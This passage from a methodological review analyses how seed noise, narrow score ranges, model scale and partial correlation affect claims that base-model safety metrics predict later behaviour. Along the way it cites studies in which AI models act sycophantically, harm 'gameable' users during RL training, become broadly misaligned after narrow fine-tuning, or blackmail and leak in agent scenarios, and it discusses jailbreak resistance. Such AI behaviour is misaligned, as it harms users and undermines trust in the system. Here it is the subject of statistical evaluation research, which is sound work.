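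Safety scores also depend on the seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small instruct models on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. The amount of noise depends on what is measured. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), two seeds of the same Qwen3-8B recipe differed by at most 2.3 points in unsafe answers to harmful requests, but by up to 8 points in refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous.

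*Signal and Noise* (2025) defines seed noise as the standard deviation of final scores across several runs with the same configuration, but notes that this is too expensive to measure for large models. It proposes using the variation among the last few checkpoints (saved copies of the model) of a single run instead. Those checkpoints share their starting weights and nearly all their training history, so this measure could miss differences that only appear between separate runs.

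### How noise weakens a correlation

The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variance across models that reflects real differences, so it depends on which differences count as real. In the jailbreak results of Chang and colleagues, the data mixture accounted for 49% of the variance, the pretraining run for 32%, and the post-training seed for the remaining 19%. For someone who wants to know about a particular base model, only the seed's 19% is noise, so a score from one post-trained copy has a reliability of 0.81. Someone comparing data mixtures must also treat the differences between pretraining runs as noise, which lowers the reliability to 0.49.

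In 1904 Charles Spearman, after whom the rank correlation is named, published a formula for the effect of noise. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, they increase the variance of each score without making the scores vary together any more than before. The correlation therefore shrinks, which statisticians call *attenuation*:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of metric × reliability of outcome)

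The formula is exact for long-run Pearson correlations and approximate for rank correlations. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, the expected correlation is 0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.6), or about 0.52. With twelve models, the probability of a significant result drops from about 87% to 39%. A good metric can therefore fail the test because researchers measured it, or the outcome, too roughly.

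Averaging repeated measurements reduces the noise in a score. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k measurements as kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of a single measurement. Averaging three independent measurements of each score would raise the reliabilities from 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.88 and 0.82, and the expected correlation from 0.52 to 0.68. Repeats reduce the noise from a source only if they vary that source. For example, asking the same post-trained model the same questions again would not reduce the noise from its post-training seed.

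RuDE already has more than enough questions. On its HealthBench pairs, Li and colleagues' bootstrap intervals extend about 3 points on either side of each score, so the standard error is about 1.5 points. The 16 base models' scores have a standard deviation of 11.3 points, so the choice of questions accounts for only about 2% of the variance. Unlimited questions should raise the HealthBench correlation only from 0.66 to about 0.67, and the wide interval across models would hardly change.

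Noise can also inflate a correlation if the two scores share it. Suppose the same AI judge grades both the metric and the outcome and is biased toward one developer's style. Its errors would raise both scores for that developer's models, making the metric appear to predict safety better than it does.

### Correcting for attenuation

Researchers can reverse the formula by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. Chang and colleagues did this when they compared how two models responded to the same jailbreaks. They estimated reliability by correlating the odd-numbered answers with the even-numbered ones, then adjusting for the full number of answers. Each correlation covered more than 3,000 prompts, so both the correlations and the reliabilities were precise.

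With twelve models, both the observed correlation and the reliabilities used to correct it for noise would be uncertain. An observed correlation of 0.52 has a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.85. If the reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, the correction divides both ends by √0.42, which gives −0.18 to 1.32, although no correlation can exceed 1. Researchers usually estimate the reliabilities by measuring the same few models twice, and errors in these estimates change the corrected correlation. It would be 0.80 with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, 0.59 with 0.9 and 0.85, and 1.16 with 0.5 and 0.4.

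The corrected correlation estimates how well the metric would predict if both scores were free of noise, which matters less to most users than how well it predicts with noisy scores. A team choosing a base model will usually have one noisy score for each candidate and will post-train the chosen model once, so the uncorrected correlation is a better guide to how often the team will choose well. The corrected correlation is more useful for deciding whether better measurement is worthwhile.

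### Ceilings and narrow ranges

Reliability also falls when the models barely differ. Suppose measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the models' true refusal rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, reliability is 100/(100 + 4), or 0.96. If the true rates have a standard deviation of only 1 point, reliability is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2.

This often happens with safety outcomes because post-training teaches nearly every model to refuse obviously harmful requests. Suppose one model refuses 99% of such requests and another 97%. On a test with 100 prompts, the worse model will tie with or beat the better one about 22% of the time. Scores near a ceiling can look stable, since a model that refuses 99% today will probably refuse 98% or 99% tomorrow, but they may be almost useless for judging which model is safer. Scores near zero have the same problem. *Safety for Whom?* avoids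 expressing the variation between seeds as a percentage of the average, because tiny absolute differences look huge when the average is near zero.

Harder prompts can reveal the differences between models again, and so can extra fine-tuning on harmless data, which separated the two models in Maini and colleagues' work. Researchers should choose the harder test before they see which tests correlate with the metric.

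A narrow range of metric scores weakens a correlation even without any measurement noise. If r is the correlation in a broad panel, and u is the spread of metric scores in a narrower group divided by their spread in the panel, the correlation in the group is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, a correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.55 when the spread among the models is half as wide. Teams seldom have to choose between an excellent base model and a terrible one, so a correlation from a panel of very different models will exaggerate how much the metric can help them.

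### Resampling seeds and leaving out models

An interval that covers only one kind of noise can be mistaken for a general margin of error, as a study of eleven models shows. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested whether model size, general capability or safety benchmark scores predict harmful behaviour after reinforcement learning. They started from instruct models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters rather than base models, but the same statistics apply.

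The researchers trained each model on conversations with simulated users, and another model rewarded it for satisfying them. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning they preferred answers that were bad for them in the long run. In the Therapy Talk setting, a gameable user might want a reason to drink. In Action Advice, users were considering a risky step such as starting to smoke, and in Political QA, gameable users wanted agreement with their ideology. The outcome was the largest gap during training between how harmfully the model treated gameable users and the others. Every model was trained with three seeds in each setting.

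Larger models behaved less harmfully in Therapy Talk (ρ = −0.84) but more harmfully in Action Advice (0.81) and Political QA (0.72). Most safety benchmarks predicted little about how harmfully models behaved. The main exception was a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Models that scored as safer on it behaved less harmfully in Action Advice (−0.87), but not in Therapy Talk (0.31).

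Eshuijs and colleagues checked these correlations with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing one of the three seeds for each model and recalculating ρ. They also recalculated ρ leaving out one model at a time. The last column below adds the confidence interval over models from Bonett and Wright's formula.

| Predictor and setting | ρ | Resampling seeds | Leaving out one model | Interval over models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
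| Size, Therapy Talk | −0.84 | −0.84 to −0.57 | −0.94 to −0.82 | −0.97 to −0.39 |
| Size, Action Advice | 0.81 | 0.31 to 0.90 | 0.60 to 0.82 | 0.32 to 0.96 |
| Size, Political QA | 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.84 | 0.12 to 0.56 | 0.13 to 0.93 |
| Capability, Political QA | 0.76 | 0.49 to 0.77 | 0.10 to 0.49 | 0.21 to 0.95 |
| Sycophancy, Therapy Talk | 0.31 | 0.04 to 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.60 | −0.37 to 0.77 |

Resampling seeds shows how much the correlation might change if the researchers retrained the same eleven models. Every resample contains all eleven, so the interval doesn't show how the correlation would change with other models. Leaving out one model at a time shows whether the result depends on a single model, but it doesn't give a confidence interval, because any two of the reduced panels share nine models. Only the last column estimates how much the correlation might change with a new panel of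 eleven, and it assumes that the models are independent.

The difference matters most for sycophancy in Therapy Talk. The seed interval excludes zero, and Eshuijs and colleagues call the relationship "tentatively supported" in their appendix. But across models, a correlation of 0.31 with n = 11 has a p-value of about 0.35, and they rightly call it insignificant in their main text.

In Therapy Talk, the full correlation with size is also at the edge of its seed interval. Attenuation would explain this if the full correlation uses each model's average over three seeds, because single runs are noisier than averages and usually give weaker correlations.

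Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the drops to 0.12 and 0.10 in Political QA to the influence of Llama-2-13B and Qwen1.5-0.5B. The figures for this setting are poor evidence that one model drives the result, because they probably contain an error or come from different versions of the data. The average of the leave-one-out correlations should be very close to the correlation for the full panel, but values between 0.12 and 0.56 cannot average to the full-panel figure of about 0.72. For sycophancy in Political QA, the full correlation is −0.57, but the leave-one-out values run from −0.03 to 0.44.

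### Why questions do not count as models

Some studies get a much larger n by correlating scores across questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruct models on several such datasets. For each question, they then compared the harmlessness of the pretrained model's answers with that of the fine-tuned model's answers.

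| Questions | Fine-tuned models | Average Pearson correlation | Share significant at p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 16 | 0.28 | 0% |
| 320 | 7 | 0.30 | 86% |
| 1,414 | 5 | 0.30 | 60% |

The average correlation is almost the same in all three rows, but a correlation must exceed about 0.51 to be significant with 24 questions and only 0.07 with 1,414. The extra questions make each fine-tuned model's correlation more precise, but they do not show whether the same relationship would appear in other models. Even among the five models tested on 1,414 questions, two had correlations within 0.07 of zero, so the other three must have averaged roughly 0.5.

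These correlations show whether a model tends to be most harmful on the same questions before and after fine-tuning. Like the correlations across occupations in the gender-bias study by Sivakumar and colleagues, they do not show how two models compare, and fine-tuning can reverse the order of the models. Suppose model A scores 60, 70 and 80 for harmlessness on three questions before fine-tuning and 40, 50 and 60 afterwards. Model B scores 70, 80 and 90 before and 20, 30 and 40 afterwards. The correlation within each model is 1, but B has the higher average before fine-tuning and the lower one afterwards. Adding a thousand questions with the same pattern would not change which model to choose.

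Correlations across questions also arise because some questions get harmful answers from almost any model. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the fine-tuned models with a pretrained model from another family as a control. If that correlation were just as high, the result would reflect the questions more than what a model keeps from its own pretraining. They also acknowledge that they should test more model families. Their study has a sample size of two for a claim about choosing base models, however many questions each model answered.

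## Scale, compute and general capability as common causes

Adding questions, seeds and models makes a correlation estimate more precise, but it does not explain why two scores are correlated. In a panel that runs from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the largest models do better on most tests both before and after post-training. That alone can make a metric appear to predict behaviour.

### How a common cause produces a correlation

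Pretraining compute can be a *confounder*, a variable that affects both the safety metric and the outcome. A model trained with more compute copes better with long prompts and subtle distinctions, which raises its metric score. Compute can also affect the outcome. For example, a larger model may be better at recognising which requests a refusal policy covers. If compute is the only link between the two scores, the metric would predict nothing among models trained with the same compute, but the scores would still correlate across the whole panel because models with more compute tend to be high on both.

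If the relationships are straight lines and compute is the only link, the size of the correlation follows from a simple rule:

correlation of metric and outcome = (correlation of compute and metric) × (correlation of compute and outcome)

If compute correlates at 0.8 with both a safety metric and the outcome it is meant to predict, and nothing else links the two, they will correlate at 0.64. With twelve models, such a metric would pass a two-sided significance test about 60% of the time. Adding more models would make matters worse, because the confidence interval would narrow around 0.64 and the p-value would shrink toward zero. The correlation would be real, but it would not help in choosing between two models trained with the same compute.

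The direction of compute's effect on each score also matters. If compute lowers both scores, they still correlate positively. If it raises one and lowers the other, it pushes the correlation down and can hide a real relationship. Compute can lower a safety score because a stronger model is better at doing harm. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks AI agents to carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. A model too weak to finish the task therefore gets a good score.

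### Five measures of scale

"Scale" can refer to several quantities:

- **Parameters** are the numbers that a model learns in training.
- **Tokens** measure how much text it trains on.
- **Compute** is the number of arithmetic operations in training, roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about twice as many operations when the training algorithm works out the correction.
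- **Capability** is how well the finished model does on tests of knowledge and reasoning. It depends on compute, but also on the quality of the data and the training method.
- **Release date** stands in for everything that developers had learned by then.

Two of Meta's models show how far parameter count and training compute can diverge. Llama-2 70B has about nine times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B, but Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens and the later model on about 15 trillion. By the formula, training took nearly the same number of operations for each, 8.4 × 10²³ and 7.2 × 10²³. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reports similar capability scores for the chat versions despite the difference in size, 1.21 and 1.10 on a scale that runs from −7.56 to 4.85 for the chat models it compares. The base versions were further apart, at 2.10 and 0.43 on a separate scale.

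Parameter count is also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi-K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion at a time, fewer than the 72 billion that Qwen2.5-72B uses.

Across a broad panel of models, though, all five measures tend to rise together. A developer with a large budget can afford more parameters and more tokens, and budgets have grown. Among the base models that Ren and colleagues tested, compute and capability had a rank correlation of 0.965. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of capability benchmarks, and warns that a wide span of release dates raises such correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models released that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

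### Parameter count and the RuDE scores

Li and colleagues' study of RuDE on sixteen base models shows how closely a metric can track model size. The table ranks the models by total parameters, average RuDE score and RuDE score on the AdvancedIF questions. Rank 1 is the lowest value, and models of equal size share the average of their ranks.

| Base model | Parameters | Size rank | Rank by average score | Rank by AdvancedIF score |
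|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 4B | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12B | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14B | 6.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14B | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 30B | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 36B | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72B | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106B | 12 | 9 | 6 |
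| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 13 | 12 | 14 |
| GLM-4.5 | 355B | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1T | 16 | 14 | 12 |

For the average score, the squared rank differences add up to 55, so ρ = 1 − 330/4080 = 0.92. For AdvancedIF they add up to 134, so ρ = 0.80. The same calculation gives 0.94 for the HealthBench questions, 0.90 for PRBench and 0.80 for WritingBench. Li and colleagues also report a score for "compliance", the group of checklist items that includes safety, and this score has a correlation of 0.89 with size. If size counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, its correlation with the average score falls from 0.92 to 0.82.

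Li and colleagues present the link with size as a point in RuDE's favour, a "scaling law" showing that larger base models have more potential. That may be true, but it raises the question of how well size alone would have predicted the instruct models' results. The correlations above set limits on the answer. If *a* is the correlation of size with the metric and *b* that of the metric with the outcome, the correlation of size with the outcome must lie within

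ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For AdvancedIF, *a* is 0.80 and *b*, the Spearman correlation, is 0.84. Li and colleagues highlight a Pearson correlation of 0.91, but the formula requires three correlations of the same kind. If *a* and *b* come from the same scores, the rank correlation between size and the outcome is between 0.35 and almost 1. Parameter count, which is easy to look up, could therefore be a much worse predictor than RuDE or a better one.

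The panel contains 118 pairs of models that differ in size. Average RuDE score and parameter count put 104 of them in the same order, so only the other 14 can show whether RuDE is better than size at ordering models of different sizes. Three of the 14 involve Seed-OSS-36B, which scored higher than three models with two to six times as many parameters. Another is Qwen3-4B against Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers tested with reinforcement learning, and RuDE ranked that pair correctly. One success is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than a high correlation across sixteen models seems to be.

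### Safetywashing and the first broad measurement

Ren and colleagues asked how closely safety benchmarks in general correlate with capability and compute. They call presenting capability improvements as safety progress "safetywashing". They analysed 27 base models and 26 chat models separately.

They tested every model on twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU and sets of mathematics and common-sense questions, and put the results on a common scale. They then used *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted combination of the twelve scores that varies most between models. This combination accounted for 78% of the variance among base models and 71% among chat models, and they used each model's value on it as that model's capability score. They calculated the rank correlation between this capability score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always means safer.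 For the chat models, they also correlated the safety benchmarks with training compute, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the 26.

The last column of the table below is the product of the two capability correlations. By the rule above, this product estimates how strongly a benchmark's scores on base models would correlate with its scores on their chat versions if capability were the only link.

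| Benchmark | Capability, base models | Capability, chat models | Compute, chat models | Product of the capability correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS (moral judgement) | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions (social bias) | 0.31 | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
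| Sycophancy | −0.66 | −0.67 | −0.67 | 0.44 |
| WMDP (lack of knowledge useful for chemical weapons) | −0.91 | −0.81 | −0.83 | 0.74 |
| HarmBench, direct harmful requests | −0.66 | −0.18 | not given | 0.12 |
| HarmBench, jailbreaks written by people | −0.79 | −0.31 | −0.15 | 0.25 |

Ren and colleagues did not compare a base model's score with the later behaviour of the same model, so the last column is only a calculation. It suggests that the risk of confounding depends heavily on the outcome measured. A team that compared ETHICS or WMDP scores before and after post-training could get a correlation of 0.6 or 0.7 from capability alone. For direct harmful requests, capability would contribute only about 0.1, so a strong correlation would need another explanation, such as the developers' habits.

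The contrast in the HarmBench rows may come from post-training. More capable base models did worse on direct harmful requests, probably because they were better at producing the harmful content requested. Refusal training seems to have weakened that link among chat models, because a capable model that refuses produces nothing harmful. But the estimates are rough, and their intervals under Bonett and Wright's formula overlap (−0.84 to −0.33 for base models, −0.53 to 0.22 for chat models). The true uncertainty is larger, because eight of the 27 base models are different sizes of Qwen1.5.

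About half of the benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capability or compute, and the researchers could not tell which ones by reasoning about what a benchmark was supposed to measure. They recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability, but caution that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. Eshuijs and colleagues reused the data and found support for that caution. The benchmarks that were largely independent of capability mostly had very low correlations with each other too, apart from the three that tested jailbreaks, so there was little sign of a general "safety" factor separate from capability.

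### What later studies found

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) tested 53 instruct models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative, so more capable models tended to look less safe.

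The accuracy score on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies publish for a new model, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may get this wrong because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

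Benchmarks of refusal and of over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), by contrast, did not simply follow capability. They were strongly and inversely related to each other, and models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A general readiness to refuse may therefore be another common cause. The scoring method can also be a common cause. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice or grading by an AI judge, resembled each other more than two benchmarks of the same concept did.

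Other results suggest that capability has no stable relation to safety. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily agents use dangerous tools, safety had a Pearson correlation of only about 0.10 with a popular ranking of chat models by human votes. Wang and colleagues combined MMLU with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, into a capability score. The score correlated at 0.60 with success on ordinary customer-service tasks across 20 models, but at −0.44 across 21 models with safety in fictional scenarios where an agent could blackmail someone or leak information. When the researchers added 19 models, the correlation with safety weakened to −0.16. The interval for the change includes zero, so the weakening may be chance, but the result gives little reason to assume that the correlation will hold for future models.

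A safety benchmark's correlation with capability also depends on how the benchmark is scored. R-Judge asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe. When Wang and colleagues scored it by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, it correlated with MMLU at 0.71. When they counted only how often the model recognised safe records, the correlation was 0.16. This second correlation had been 0.85 in their first nine models, so a researcher who stopped there would have concluded that this score, too, mostly measured capability.

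### When pooling reverses the sign

A common cause can inflate a correlation, and it can also produce *Simpson's paradox*, in which a relationship that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) encountered this problem with three models for African languages in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*. They trained each model to recognise names in one language and tested it in another, for all 132 ordered pairs of twelve languages. Their predictor was the "cosine gap", which measures how much closer together a model places translations of the same sentence than unrelated sentences.

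| Model | Language pairs | Average gap | Average test score (F1) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriBERTa | 132 | 0.035 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| AfroXLM-R | 132 | 0.010 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Serengeti | 132 | 0.004 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| All three | 396 | | | −0.18 |

Within each model, a larger gap was associated with better transfer. But AfriBERTa had by far the largest gaps and the worst test scores, perhaps partly because its pretraining had covered only six of the twelve languages. In the pooled data, this difference between models outweighed the pattern within them. All four correlations are highly significant by the usual test, so someone who had only the pooled correlation could not have detected this problem from its p-value.

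The data points are language pairs and there are only three models, so the study provides no direct evidence about safety metrics. The same arithmetic could easily apply to them, though. For example, three small base models might continue 70%, 75% and 80% of harmful openings harmlessly, while their instruct versions refuse 80%, 83% and 86% of harmful requests. Three large models, which are better at continuing any text, might score only 40%, 45% and 50% on the metric, but their developer has trained them to refuse 92%, 95% and 98% of harmful requests. The metric ranks the models perfectly at each size, but ρ across all six is −0.54, so a team that relied on the pooled figure would discard a metric that works.

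### The developer's own post-training

Developers' concern about misuse, like scale, could be a common cause in a panel of released models. A concerned developer may filter dangerous material out of its pretraining data and also put a lot of work into refusal training. The filtering would improve the base model's score and the refusal training would improve the instruct model's behaviour, so the two measurements would correlate across developers even if filtering had no effect on the finished model. Another developer might skip filtering because it trusts its refusal training, which would push the correlation down. Without records of what each developer did, nobody can tell which pattern dominates in a given panel.

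There is better evidence that developers differ in safety for reasons other than capability. Wang and colleagues adjusted their safety rankings for capability and compared seven developers, each with at least three models. They measured the remaining differences with ε², which runs from about 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of the variation associated with the developer. It was 0.34 for the blackmail and leaking scenarios and 0.57 for resistance to jailbreaks. When they left out one developer at a time, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 for the scenarios and from 0.41 to 0.69 for jailbreak resistance. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety was positive for some developers and negative for others, and its average was close to zero.

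These figures cannot separate the effects of a developer's pretraining from those of its post-training, because the study tested only finished models. One pair comes closer, since Meta lists Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B as fine-tuned from the same base model. Their safety scores on AgentHarm were 0.78 and 0.39, but any metric measured on the base model would give both the same score. Each model had only one run, and the AgentHarm score mixes refusals with failed attempts, but a gap that large suggests that post-training can matter as much as anything a base-model metric could detect.

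Using the same post-training for every base model removes differences in post-training as a confounder, but not differences due to scale. The same recipe may also work better at some model sizes than others.

### Forecasting and comparing at a fixed size

Whether to control for scale depends on what the metric is for. Someone who wants to forecast the behaviour of all kinds of models has no reason to do so. If larger models really do become safer assistants, a metric that rises with size helps predict safety even if what it measures doesn't make models safer, and removing the effect of size would make the forecast worse.

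The forecaster does have to show that the metric predicts better than parameter count, or improves the prediction when added to it, because anyone who can run a base model already knows how many parameters it has. The relation between scale and safety must also stay the same in future models. One reason to doubt that it will is the weaker correlation in Wang and colleagues' larger panel. Another is the reinforcement learning study by Eshuijs and colleagues, where larger models behaved less harmfully in one setting and more harmfully in two others.

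A correlation that comes entirely from scale cannot help a team choose between two data filters for a model of a fixed size, because both candidates are the same size. It is no use to this team even if it forecasts well across the market. The same is true for a company whose hardware limits it to models of about 14 billion parameters, and RuDE's panel contains only two models of that size.

Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, a common measure of calibration that can be a fair way to compare two calibration methods on the same model but misleads when used to compare different models. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The Brier score adds together a calibration error and a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across chat models, it correlated at 0.955 with accuracy on MMLU, while the calibration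 error alone correlated at 0.20.

Ren and colleagues think that an agreement to use such measures only for comparisons within one model would be unlikely to last. Once a benchmark is popular, developers are under pressure to improve their scores by any means, and using a more capable model is the easiest way. Ren and colleagues would rather build metrics that separate out capability from the start. But some real safety properties may improve with capability, and a metric built to ignore capability could miss them. They accept that some properties improve this way, and argue that researchers should then work on problems that scaling will not solve. That is sensible advice for setting research priorities, but a team deciding which model to release still needs to know how safe it is, whether or not its safety comes from greater capability.

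Capability is also hard to control for, even among models of the same size, because it can be a *mediator*, a step through which the training data affects the outcome. Suppose a filter removes badly written pages as well as harmful ones. The base model becomes more capable, and after post-training it is better at recognizing disguised harmful requests. The filter has made the assistant safer by making it more capable. A researcher who compared only models of equal capability would exclude that benefit and might conclude that the filter did nothing.

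Timing helps to tell the two roles apart. A developer normally sets the number of parameters and the token budget before training, so the choice of filter cannot change them. Holding them fixed removes the confounding and leaves the filter's effects intact, unless the filter is so strict that the developer runs short of text and trains on fewer tokens. Researchers measure capability after training, when it already reflects both the compute and the data. Adjusting for capability removes some of the confounding by scale but can also remove part of the effect the team is looking for.

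## Partial correlation and its limits in small samples

Researchers who use released models cannot choose the models' sizes, but they can try to adjust for size afterwards. The usual tool is *partial correlation*, the correlation left between two scores after removing the part of each that a third variable predicts. If x is the metric, y the outcome and z the size of the model, the formula is

ρxy·z = (ρxy − ρxz ρyz) / √((1 − ρxz²)(1 − ρyz²))

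The product ρxz ρyz is the correlation that size would produce if it were the only link between the two scores. The numerator subtracts this product from the observed correlation, and the denominator rescales the difference because both scores vary less once the part predicted by size is removed.

### Ranks and residuals

Another way to compute the same partial correlation is to rank the models on all three variables and fit two straight lines, one predicting the metric ranks from the size ranks and the other predicting the outcome ranks from the size ranks. The partial correlation is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted ranks.

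Partial correlation can correct for model size in the last section's example of six invented models, three small and three large. The metric ordered the models perfectly within each size, but the correlation across all six was −0.54. With ties averaged, the three small models each have size rank 2 and the three large ones each have size rank 5.

| Model | Size rank | Metric rank | Metric residual | Outcome rank | Outcome residual |
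|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 1 | 2 | 4 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Small 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Small 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Large 1 | 5 | 1 | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| Large 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Large 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The two columns of residuals are identical, so the partial correlation is 1. The formula gives the same result. Size correlates at −0.88 with the metric and 0.88 with the outcome, so the numerator is −0.54 + 0.77 = 0.23 and the denominator is 1 − 0.77 = 0.23.

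The two methods match only if each ρ in the formula is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. The shortcut based on Σd² is inexact when models tie, and here it would give a partial correlation of 0.11 instead of 1. In the panel Li and colleagues used to test RuDE, only two pairs of models tie on size, and the difference is negligible.

Software packages and published studies also vary in whether they rank the data before or after adjusting for the controls. *Complement and immunoglobulin profiles in ANCA-associated vasculitis with renal involvement*, a medical study, ranked its two variables first, regressed the ranks on the controls and took the Pearson correlation of the residuals. *Sleep–Wake Disturbances in Patients With Chronic Pain* regressed the raw values and took the Spearman correlation of the residuals. The second method removes only the controls' linear effect on the original scale,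 so it can give a different result when a few models are far larger than the rest. Anyone reporting a "partial Spearman correlation" should therefore say which method they used.

### RuDE after adjusting for size

For the AdvancedIF benchmark, Li and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.84 between RuDE and the instruct models' results, and RuDE's correlation with parameter count is 0.80. They do not report the correlation between parameter count and the results, so the partial correlation has to be calculated for a range of possible values of that correlation. The intervals below use Bonett and Wright's standard error, with n reduced by one for the control variable, √((1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 4)).

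| Correlation of size and outcome | Partial correlation | 95% interval | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.96 | < 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.16 to 0.89 | 0.008 |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.02 to 0.84 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 0.46 | −0.10 to 0.80 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.43 | −0.13 to 0.78 | 0.11 |

For a value of 0.80, for example, the calculation is (0.84 − 0.64)/0.36 = 0.56.

The partial correlation in this sample is at least 0.43, whatever the missing correlation between parameter count and the outcome is. For the partial correlation to be zero, that missing value would have to be 0.84/0.80, or 1.05, which is impossible. Parameter count therefore cannot explain all of the observed correlation among these sixteen models. But the intervals are so wide that the data are compatible both with a metric that adds almost nothing to parameter count and with one that predicts the outcome very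 well among models of the same size.

A partial correlation can be nearly as high as the original. Across 21 base models, *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) found a correlation of 0.90 between performance across languages and a measure of how much languages share internal representations. The correlation was still 0.84 after controlling for the logarithm of parameter count.

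### What each control costs

Every control uses up one *degree of freedom*, which is roughly one independent piece of information. With *k* controls, the test of a partial correlation uses the t distribution with n − 2 − k degrees of freedom, and the n − 3 in the interval formula becomes n − k − 3. In a large study this hardly matters. A researcher with twelve models who wants to control for parameters, training tokens and release date would notice it:

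| Controls, 12 models | Degrees of freedom | Critical value (two-sided) | 95% interval around 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.576 | −0.02 to 0.89 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.602 | −0.06 to 0.89 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.632 | −0.11 to 0.90 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.666 | −0.17 to 0.92 |

With three controls, twelve models give as much precision as nine models with none. (The critical values come from the t approximation, so the first is slightly below the exact 0.587.)

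The table understates the practical drawback of adding controls, because they usually lower the correlation as well as widen the interval. The number of models also limits how many controls can be used. With ten controls and twelve models, the residuals can vary in only one direction, so the partial correlation is always exactly 1 or −1, even if every score is random.

### When the metric and size nearly coincide

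A partial correlation that controls for model size depends on the differences between each model's metric score and the score its size would predict. If the metric follows size closely, these differences are very small, a problem called *collinearity*.

RuDE's HealthBench scores have a rank correlation of 0.94 with parameter count, so size accounts for 88% of the variance in the metric's ranks. The metric's correlation with the outcome is 0.66, but the correlation between size and the outcome is unpublished. If it is 0.60, the partial correlation between the metric and the outcome, controlling for size, is 0.35. At 0.70 the partial correlation is 0.01, and at 0.80 it is −0.45. The metric could therefore be useful, useless or misleading, depending on modest differences in the unpublished correlation.

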